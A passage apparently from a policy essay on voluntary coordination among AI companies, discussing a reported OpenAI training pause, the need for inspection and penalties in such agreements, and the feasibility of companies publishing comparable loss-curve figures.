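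The delay also hurts the members themselves. OpenAI said that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. A gas company that fixes a leak, by contrast, can sell the gas. Each AI company would like the others to stop but has a reason to continue, so the agreement would need outside inspection and some penalty for leaving. The climate coalition had neither, and OpenAI has not proposed either.

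Publishing comparable figures is much more feasible for a voluntary group. OpenAI and Anthropic released their loss curves within two weeks of each other, without a treaty or a secretariat. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers could do the same, and if one company refused, the others' figures would still be useful. An outside body could then check the figures on the same texts, and governments could use them if they later decided to make a limit compulsory.
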